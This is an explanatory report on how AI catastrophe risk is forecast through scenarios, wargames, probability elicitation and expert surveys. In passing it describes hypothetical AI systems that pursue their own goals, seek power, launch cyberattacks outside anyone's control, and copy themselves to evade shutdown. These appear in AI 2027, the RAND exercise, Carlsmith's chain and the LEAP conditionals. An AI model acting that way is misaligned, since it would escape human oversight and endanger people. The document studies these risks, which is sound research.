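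The authors also discovered a gap in their thinking when they tried to write a good ending in which humanity has much longer than a few months to make AI safe. They could not think of any sufficiently realistic geopolitical events that would allow it. Lifland considered this a useful discovery. It is evidence about how hard such a future is to reach under the authors' assumptions, though a diplomat might have found a route they missed.

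According to Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, the scenario can be read either as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI companies. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, discussed this difference with the writer Jasmine Sun, he recalled an earlier exercise in which some people wrote a timeline with dates and others described a day in a character's life. Dates make it easier to find out later what a story got wrong.

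Sarma and colleagues defend stories by pointing out that science fiction explored cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either existed. A fair test would also have to count the imagined technologies that never arrived.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its first scenario with AI 2040: Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain that Plan A is a proposal for how to manage AI, not a prediction.

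### Games in which other people answer back

Unlike someone writing a scenario, who controls every character, a player in a game has to deal with opponents who have their own plans. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

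In the usual version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. Teams can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the choices together and rolls dice for uncertain outcomes, including whether the most advanced AI is safe.

Some outcomes recurred in many games. Governments and companies spied on one another and stole AI secrets. Companies told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, and a few games included the use of nuclear weapons. When teams did agree to slow down or to develop AI jointly, at least one team usually cheated. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with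 the most advanced AI a chance to delay deployment over safety concerns, and no team took it.

The lessons come from the memories of three facilitators, who had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Before the study, a fourth author gave each of them the forms from their own games, and each separately listed answers to three agreed questions. The fourth author then led a session in which they grouped their answers into 12 clusters of recurring behaviour. Listing answers separately gave each facilitator a chance to record something the others had not noticed. But the three had compared notes for years and had designed the game.

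Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and some of the findings seem to follow from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. Players also risk less than real executives do, since a team that deploys unsafe AI on the last turn loses only a game that was about to end.

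The findings about China need particular caution because the games show how the players imagine the Chinese government, which may behave quite differently. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The facilitators report that players portrayed the Chinese government as more consistent than the American one and at least as careful about AI safety. They say that over the years they themselves became more accepting of China winning the race, provided that an agreement protects the independence of Western states.

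The most interesting finding about minority views is that players often objected to a scenario in which one company becomes so rich that it gains control over the future. The facilitators say the players may be judging markets realistically, or may find it hard to imagine something extreme. They cite the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent. It shows that a company can gain that kind of power, but not that an AI company would get past today's governments.

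Later games have mostly begun closer to the crisis. The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times. Each run starts in April 2027 of the project's scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. Cyberattacks occur every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs end in a third world war. Because the starting position assumes very fast progress, no run can cover a future in which AI stalls before that point.

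*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants play senior US security officials. A huge cyberattack hits the country, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had launched the attack. The organisers supplied the catastrophe, but the players found a practical problem in responding to it: a government may have to act before it knows whether its opponent is a state.

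### Putting numbers on the scenarios

Most of these exercises do not use probabilities. An exception is the AI Pathways workshop, which the forecasting platform Metaculus held in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI advanced and how far countries and companies cooperated. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers ranked these developments with the experts, identified policies that might affect the top twenty or so, and turned the results into forecasting questions.

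About 20 people took part over two days, and an average of five or six answered each question. The published forecasts are medians, and with so few people, one answer can change a median a lot. For example, in a comparison of hardware policies, the report gives median probabilities of 51% and 68% that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. Suppose five forecasters had answered 20%, 40%, 51%, 68% and 90%, for a median of 51%. Replacing the one who answered 20% with someone who answered 70% would raise the median to 68%, so changing one participant could make as much difference as changing the policy. Metaculus itself warned readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

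The workshop's stories may have been more useful than its medians. In one, a terrorist cell uses a language model to blackmail politicians in five countries, mixing real secrets with convincing fakes. Several politicians kill themselves and somebody assassinates another. The scandal leads governments to agree on a treaty banning the largest AI training runs. This path is unusual because a serious disaster makes the world safer. The story also assumes that China remains at least five years behind. By early 2025, CFG was changing one of its own endings because new models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba suggested the gap might be narrowing.

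### What each kind of exercise finds and misses

The three methods treat an unpopular idea, such as a company capturing the future, very differently. A grid needs only a state for monopoly and a state for weak government, and the idea will appear in many combinations whether or not anyone believes it. Someone writing a scenario has to explain why no government breaks up or seizes the company. In a game, players on the government teams can try to do either, and the company captures the future only if they fail.

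Each method has produced different surprises. The grid of Kilian and colleagues drew attention to the danger of many weak systems acting together, while discussion of AI catastrophe often concentrates on one very powerful system. AI 2027 describes a peace agreement between the United States and China that looks like a success, although the AI systems on both sides are pursuing their own goals. In Intelligence Rising, war repeatedly broke out before the most advanced AI existed, because the side losing the AI race feared what the winner would do with it.

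Each method also misses different things. A grid cannot contain anything outside its dimensions, and it doesn't show how one state leads to another. A written scenario follows only one or two paths, and its author will tend to leave out shocks that are individually unlikely. Games favour rapid conflict among the few actors their designers chose. Intelligence Rising gave the main roles to large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and its facilitators concede that small start-ups turned out to produce many of the best systems. A slow loss of human influence over several decades would also be hard to play out in an afternoon.

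Using several methods should therefore reveal more than repeating one, but only if different people take part. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who advised CFG, which also used AI 2027's estimates of computing power. All five Intelligence Rising games at conferences took place at effective altruism events, where many people already worry about AI. Sceptics who expect AI to be an ordinary technology are less likely to take part. When several exercises arrive at an arms race between the United States and China, it may be because the danger is real or because many of the participants have read the same things.

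It is also unclear whether any of the surprises were new. Kilian and colleagues modelled their network of weak systems closely on earlier work by the researcher Eric Drexler. None of these projects reports a comparison group that simply brainstormed, whereas the torpedo experiment tested premortems against an alternative. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think their game changed players' beliefs, but this is an impression from talking to players, and a proper study was still under way when they published.

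Accuracy would be easier to test if participants also made predictions that can be checked soon. In a modified version of Lifland's workshop for a student group, the organisers replaced the questions about superintelligence and disaster with forecasts of seven measures of AI performance on 31 January 2025. They later decided that seven was too many for the time available and that about three would have been better. Such forecasts can show who understands the near future of AI, but someone who predicts next year's test scores correctly may still be wrong about a catastrophe.

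## How can a very small probability be elicited reliably?

A panel's estimates of how likely a scenario is become unreliable below about 1%. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He recalls that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

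Mistakes near zero are also lopsided. An expert who believes a probability is 0.1% can understate it by at most 0.1 percentage points but can easily overstate it by several.

Some experimental evidence also supports the worry that people judge an event more probable when they can easily imagine it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors considered a murder defendant's claim that his DNA matched the sample only by coincidence. Jurors seemed to give this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

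### The same event in different words

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published support theory in 1994. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event behind it. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

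where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for the alternative.

Naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, usually raises the total probability people give it, because each name brings its own evidence to mind. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a random death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler's theory also accounts for the fault-tree experiments, where people gave too little probability to causes missing from the diagram.

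Suppose an expert's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 2 and her support for "it does not" is 98, so she gives a probability of 2/100, or 2%. If the organiser replaces the first description with a list of cyberattacks, engineered diseases and loss of control, her support for it might rise to 4, and her answer to 4/102, or 3.9%. If he instead lists ways governments and engineers could prevent a catastrophe, her support for "it does not" might rise to 150, and her answer would fall to 2/152, or 1.3%. An organiser who lists only the dangers will tend to get higher probabilities than one who lists only the safeguards, even though both lists may be accurate.

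Many people have a smallest probability that they are willing to write down. If an expert never goes below 0.1%, her estimates for twenty separate routes to catastrophe will add up to at least 2%, however unlikely she thinks they are.

In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this break would also happen. The invasion and the break together cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the typical estimates were 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the break alone. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break that the first group had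 apparently not thought of.

Attaching probabilities to the parts can have the opposite effect. Psychologists have found that people judge an outcome less likely after they learn the probabilities of the separate routes to it, which are necessarily lower than the total, even when the experimenters also state the total. Later experiments confirmed the effect but traced some of it to a few people who combined the numbers wrongly. An organiser who shows a panel ten routes to catastrophe may therefore raise its estimate if the list has no numbers, but lower it if each route comes with a tiny percentage.

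### Multiplying steps and dividing totals

One way to avoid asking for a tiny number is to split the scenario into steps, ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the answers. Six steps at 45% each give 0.8%, but forecasters never have to estimate a probability below 45%.

The weakness of multiplying step probabilities is that small differences between experts compound. If one expert gives each of six steps an 80% chance and another gives each 60%, their results are 26% (0.8⁶) and 5% (0.6⁶). They differ by a factor of five, although both think every step is more likely than not.

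The product can also be too low for reasons that have nothing to do with the scenario. People hesitate to write 98% even when a step is nearly certain. They forget to condition on the earlier steps, so they judge the fifth step as things look today, not as they would look if the first four had already happened. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 named six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate, gave him about 50% at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who wins the early primaries has better than even odds in the later ones.

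The best-known chain for AI is the one that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
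| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The table shows readers exactly where they disagree with Carlsmith, which the 5% figure alone would not. Reviewers who worked through the same steps still reached totals that differed by a factor of about a million, and Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% a year later.

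Entrants in a 2023 essay contest on AI risk, held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a total and dividing it. Forecasters on Metaculus had estimated a 38% chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI. The entrants divided this by 65%, their estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and got a 26% risk if such AI arrives by then.

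They then split the catastrophes into 16 kinds by whether competition is intense, whether AI improves suddenly, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI has the aims its makers intended. For each kind they estimated how often loss of control would be the cause and how often humanity would never recover. These estimates gave a 5.7% probability of a permanent catastrophe through loss of control, and 6.0% through other routes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI makes worse. Carlsmith's comparable figure, without his first step, is 7.9%.

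A partition of this kind has two advantages over a chain. It has a place for routes that the chain omits, and naming another kind of catastrophe cannot inflate the total, because the shares must add up to 100%. But the 16 branches do not test the total, which came from Metaculus forecasts whose reasoning the entrants could not inspect. The total also depends on dividing by the chance of artificial general intelligence, which the entrants' source gave as more than 65%. If that chance were 90%, the 26% would become 19%, and both final figures would shrink by about a quarter. The division also assumes that no AI catastrophe counted by Metaculus could happen unless such AI arrives by 2070.

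### Percentages or "1 in X"

The most striking evidence that these estimates are fragile comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute added to its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters forecast and debated risks to humanity. The institute asked 912 college graduates from the general public some of the same questions. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

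The institute then gave the same group a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked respondents to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

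A follow-up makes it hard to believe that the first answers were careless and the second considered. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, neither their percentage nor their odds should be treated as a probability and multiplied by eight billion to estimate expected deaths.

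The experiment also changed both the answer format and the list of examples at once. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the tournament, one reader expected the odds format to have a large effect even with few examples. People mostly see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, so 0.1% feels low while one in a thousand feels high. Another reader suspected that the examples were responsible, and wanted to see the lightning and newborn president examples expressed as percentages. That comparison would be easy to run and would show which reader is right.

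How much of this applies to experts is unknown. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for people who had already formed a view and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be large. If the second form lowered an expert's 3% by a factor of only 100, she would say 0.03%. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the second form on either group.

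If one expert writes 1% and another writes 0.001%, we can't tell from their answers alone whether they disagree about AI or both just mean "very unlikely". A panel can therefore appear to include a minority view when its members actually agree.

### Scoring a one-in-a-thousand forecast

With most forecasts, organisers can wait for the outcome and see which format or forecaster did better. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. For forecasts of 0.1% and 1% the scores are:

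| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998001 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

If the event does not happen, the two forecasters' scores differ by 0.000099, although one gave a probability ten times higher than the other. A forecaster would lose about as much by saying 50.01% instead of 50%. If the event does happen, both get close to the worst possible score.

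Asking more questions helps, but slowly. Suppose the true probability is 1% on every question, and one expert says 1% while her colleague says 0.1%. Her average advantage is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 per question, which luck can easily outweigh. She gets the better total score only if more than 0.55% of the events happen, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts. With 300 questions, that means at least two events. She should expect three, but there is a 20% chance of one or none, in which case her colleague gets the better total. The chance of the wrong ranking is still 7% with 1,000 questions, and it stays below 5% only with about 1,300 or more.

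The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster based on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, distinguishes small probabilities better and needs only roughly 800 questions. But it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% about an event that occurs. Telling 0.01% from 0.1% takes about ten times as many questions under either rule.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI are not, because one unexpected advance could resolve dozens of them the same way. The answers will also take a long time to arrive. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, since feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

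Nassim Taleb and colleagues went further and called superforecasting research a "masquerade". *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply, treats it as an open question how much superforecasting methods can improve judgements about rare, high-impact events. It also questions whether Taleb's side can justify extreme precautions without tacitly judging how probable such events are. The arithmetic above supports Taleb on the narrower point, because a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that someone can tell 0.1% from 1%, but we still need to choose between those two probabilities.

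### A share of the panel reported as a probability

When a forecast cannot be resolved objectively, organisers sometimes ask forecasters to predict what a future panel will decide. This can go wrong, as it did in the first LEAP report, in November 2025. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that date, choose each description as the best match. The institute reported these predicted percentages as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

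These are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

so her correct answer to the question is well above her probability. The institute scores these answers by squared error, which rewards the average. If it had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share in the likelier case.

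The distortion is greatest for a tail scenario. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 1% chance and expects 5% of the panel to choose it mistakenly should answer 5.9%, almost six times her real estimate.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem that month. Bouchard had already objected that the report left out the words "best matching", which matter because panellists had to choose one of the three descriptions even if none fitted. The institute accepted that point quickly but took longer to accept the objection about shares, which the pseudonymous blogger titotal raised with its researchers. By 2 December they had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, and had made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the survey.

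The correction fixed the description of the question but could not change the answers respondents had given. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one respondent said he had misread it. The 23% figure therefore probably mixes shares and probabilities in unknown proportions.

The institute chose this design because it wanted a question it could score in 2030. One of its researchers also said the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this, since the question was one of 18. Titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding separate, scoreable questions about the panel. This would have taken respondents a little more time, but readers could have distinguished the probability estimates from the answers about the panel.

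### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is to give forecasters reference events, the examples with known probabilities in the institute's second form. Many hazards can serve as reference events. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of death at 1 in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks, 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. In her interview with Karger, Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. He then said the true figure was about 1 in 50,000.

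There is little systematic evidence on how to elicit very small probabilities reliably. Researchers have long used lists of comparison risks, known as risk ladders, to explain dangers to the public, but according to *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, no one had previously studied them systematically as a way to obtain estimates. Karger described an experiment led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov in which some ways of asking produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others. It had only a few hundred participants so far, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute lists better methods for low-probability forecasts among the topics it still wants to study.

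Such experiments can use deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, because the researchers can look up the answers. This avoids the shortage of resolved questions, but a method that helps people estimate a risk with a century of statistics may not help with one that has no past cases. In the meantime, organisers can at least spread the examples over the whole range and vary the lowest one between respondents. If the answers fall when the lowest example does, they reflect the example rather than the respondents' own estimates of the risk.

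Odds let an expert write a very small number without counting decimal places. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A fixed denominator avoids this because 10 in 10,000 is visibly less than 100 in 10,000. This advice is about presenting numbers to readers, and it doesn't show that experts estimate better in frequencies. Still, asking for the same estimate as both a percentage and a frequency is a simple check. If an expert writes 1% on one page and 1 in 50,000 on the next, she can say which she meant before anyone averages her answer.

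For quantities such as deaths or economic damage, organisers can ask for a full distribution. They can divide the range into bins and ask for the probability of each, or name a probability and ask for the matching quantity, such as the number of deaths that the expert thinks has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. With the second method, experts never have to produce a tiny probability, but it is less natural for a yes-or-no event such as extinction. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, describe bins as the common practice in forecasting tournaments and note that a significant gap remains in research on the subject.

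Conditional questions ask how likely a distant risk would be if some nearer event did or did not happen. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' estimates of AI risk. This is evidence that experts can name such events, but not that their final probabilities become more accurate as a result.

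The answers do allow a check on consistency. In another of the institute's projects, people sceptical of AI risk put the danger by 2100 at 0.1%. They said they would raise this to 1% if an independent body found by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off, and they gave that finding a chance of about 1%. If we treat the group as one person, futures with the finding contribute 0.01 × 1%, or 0.01 percentage points, to the 0.1% risk. The other 0.09 points must come from futures without it, so the organiser can ask what happens in those. The sceptics' 1% for the finding is also a very small probability and has the same problems, but it resolves by 2030.

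## How far do experts disagree about catastrophe from AI?

Two panels of experts recently estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030. The first panel's average estimate was 21.5% for a single type of risk, while the second panel's median was 0.3% for AI as a whole. Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions of catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion could count on the first panel, while the second required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. But experts also disagree widely when they answer the same question.

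### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which the team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

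The survey has three versions of its main question about catastrophe, and each respondent sees one at random. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the second, they estimate the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause that outcome. The third is the general version limited to the next 100 years.

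In the 2024 round, answers to the general version had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered any version, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a median of 10%, with a quarter of the researchers answering 1% or less and another quarter answering 25% or more.

Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify much the same policies, since both are far too high. That is a fair point about the middle of the distribution, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million, and some of the survey's respondents answered 0%.

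The median for the general question doubled in a year, from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when only a few answers change. If 49% of a panel answer 10% or more and most of the others answer 5%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two more people in every hundred move up to 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, so the researchers may have changed their minds less than the medians suggest.

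The earlier rounds had similar medians. In the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers each divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. In 2022 and 2023, the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

In 2023, the median answer was 5% for the general question, which covers loss of control and every other cause, but 10% for the question about loss of control alone. The broader event cannot be less likely than the narrower one. Support theory would explain the inconsistency, because the narrower question names a way for the disaster to happen. AI Impacts itself lists such inconsistencies among the survey's main weaknesses.

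Respondents may also give catastrophe a high probability without it being their main worry. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for how it framed the question. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud. But they show that how alarmed a panel looks can depend on whether the organisers bring up extinction.

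### How LEAP separates risk from the pace of progress

AI Impacts writes to thousands of researchers once, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to a standing panel in each wave of LEAP. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who explain their forecasts in writing. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

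The experts gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A later post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), gives the median forecasts that assume neither scenario.

| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
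|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress increases the risk more than twelvefold by 2030 and roughly fivefold by 2050 and 2100. The institute's summary gives only the fivefold figure.

Conditional questions can show that two experts disagree about AI progress and not about its dangers. Suppose both accept the medians for 2050, and for simplicity treat the slow and rapid worlds as the only possibilities. One expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 80%:

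- first expert: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%
- second expert: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

Their overall forecasts differ by a factor of three, even though they agree on how dangerous each world would be. More evidence about how fast AI is improving would bring their forecasts closer, but an argument about whether AI can escape control would not.

Forecasters disagreed in two other ways in their written explanations. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as a warning, so that governments would act before a tenth of humanity died. A low estimate from one of these forecasters is partly a prediction of good policy, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for having no policy. Forecasters also disagreed about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. Those who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every danger that a disaster without it is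 hard to imagine. Others saw pandemics and wars as large risks in their own right, so two people could expect the same war but disagree about whether to count it as a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

A wide range of possible outcomes can mean that experts disagree or that each is unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that disagreement between experts and individual experts' uncertainty each account for roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts across all LEAP questions.

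The standard way to calculate such a split uses the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If each expert gives a range of outcomes with probabilities attached, then

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose two experts forecast the share of American working hours in which people will use AI in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 percentage points. Each expert's own variance is therefore 10² = 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, and half of it comes from disagreement. If the experts talked until they agreed on 20% but remained as unsure as before, the total would fall only to 100.

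The same calculation works for a yes-or-no event. If the panel's mean probability is m, the total variance is m × (1 − m). In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, m was 0.162 for the general question, so the total variance was 0.136. The standard deviation of the answers was 23 percentage points, so their variance was 0.23², or 0.053. Disagreement therefore accounted for about 39% of the total, close to the half found in LEAP.

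However, the split is misleading for rare events. If half of a panel says 0.1% and the other half says 1.9%, one side thinks the catastrophe is nineteen times as likely as the other does. The mean is 1%, the total variance is 0.0099, and the variance between experts is 0.009², or 0.000081, so disagreement makes up less than 1% of the total. The rest is uncertainty about whether the event will happen, which would remain even if everyone agreed. LEAP's half-and-half result is an average over questions on many subjects, so it doesn't measure how much the panel disagrees about a catastrophe.

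### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues carried out their study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in three Delphi rounds in late 2025, and published it in June 2026. Their 272 experts estimated how much harm each of the 24 risks would cause by late 2030 by spreading their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. For example, an expert who gave the five levels 10%, 15%, 25%, 30% and 20% would be assigning the risk an average severity of 3.35 on the scale from 1 to 5, and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

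The researchers then averaged these distributions over the panel, which gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies do nothing new. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 16.6% for competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. With practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts gave substantial probability to the middle levels of harm as well as the top one, so they seem to have been sure there would be some harm but unsure how bad it would be.

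The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, is a range for the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates can vary much more. For example, an average of 10% could come from a hundred experts who all say 10%, or from ninety who say 2% and ten who say 82%.

The panel's priorities better show how divided it was. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports how often experts put each risk among their top three. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. If the experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most popular choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict.

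Adding up the 24 probabilities would be wrong because the risks overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that 10% is only a convenient reference level, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

### Why the headline figures are hard to compare

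The three panels asked about different events, over different periods, and reported different statistics:

| Panel | Taken | What counts | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| LEAP | May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2050 | Median 2% |
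| MIT Delphi | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |

The threshold matters most for the MIT figure. LEAP's smaller harm event, which the median expert thought 62% likely by 2050, has the same $100 billion threshold as the MIT study's top level. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about 16% by 2031, though the institute may have meant an unconditional 25%. Both figures are close to the MIT panel's 21.5% and far from the 0.3% that LEAP experts gave for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. On this evidence, the two panels disagree much less than their headline figures suggest.

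A financial threshold also includes some fairly ordinary harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. An expert on the MIT panel could therefore imagine a catastrophe consisting of a few years of fraud. Saeri and colleagues admit that harms at the same level may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

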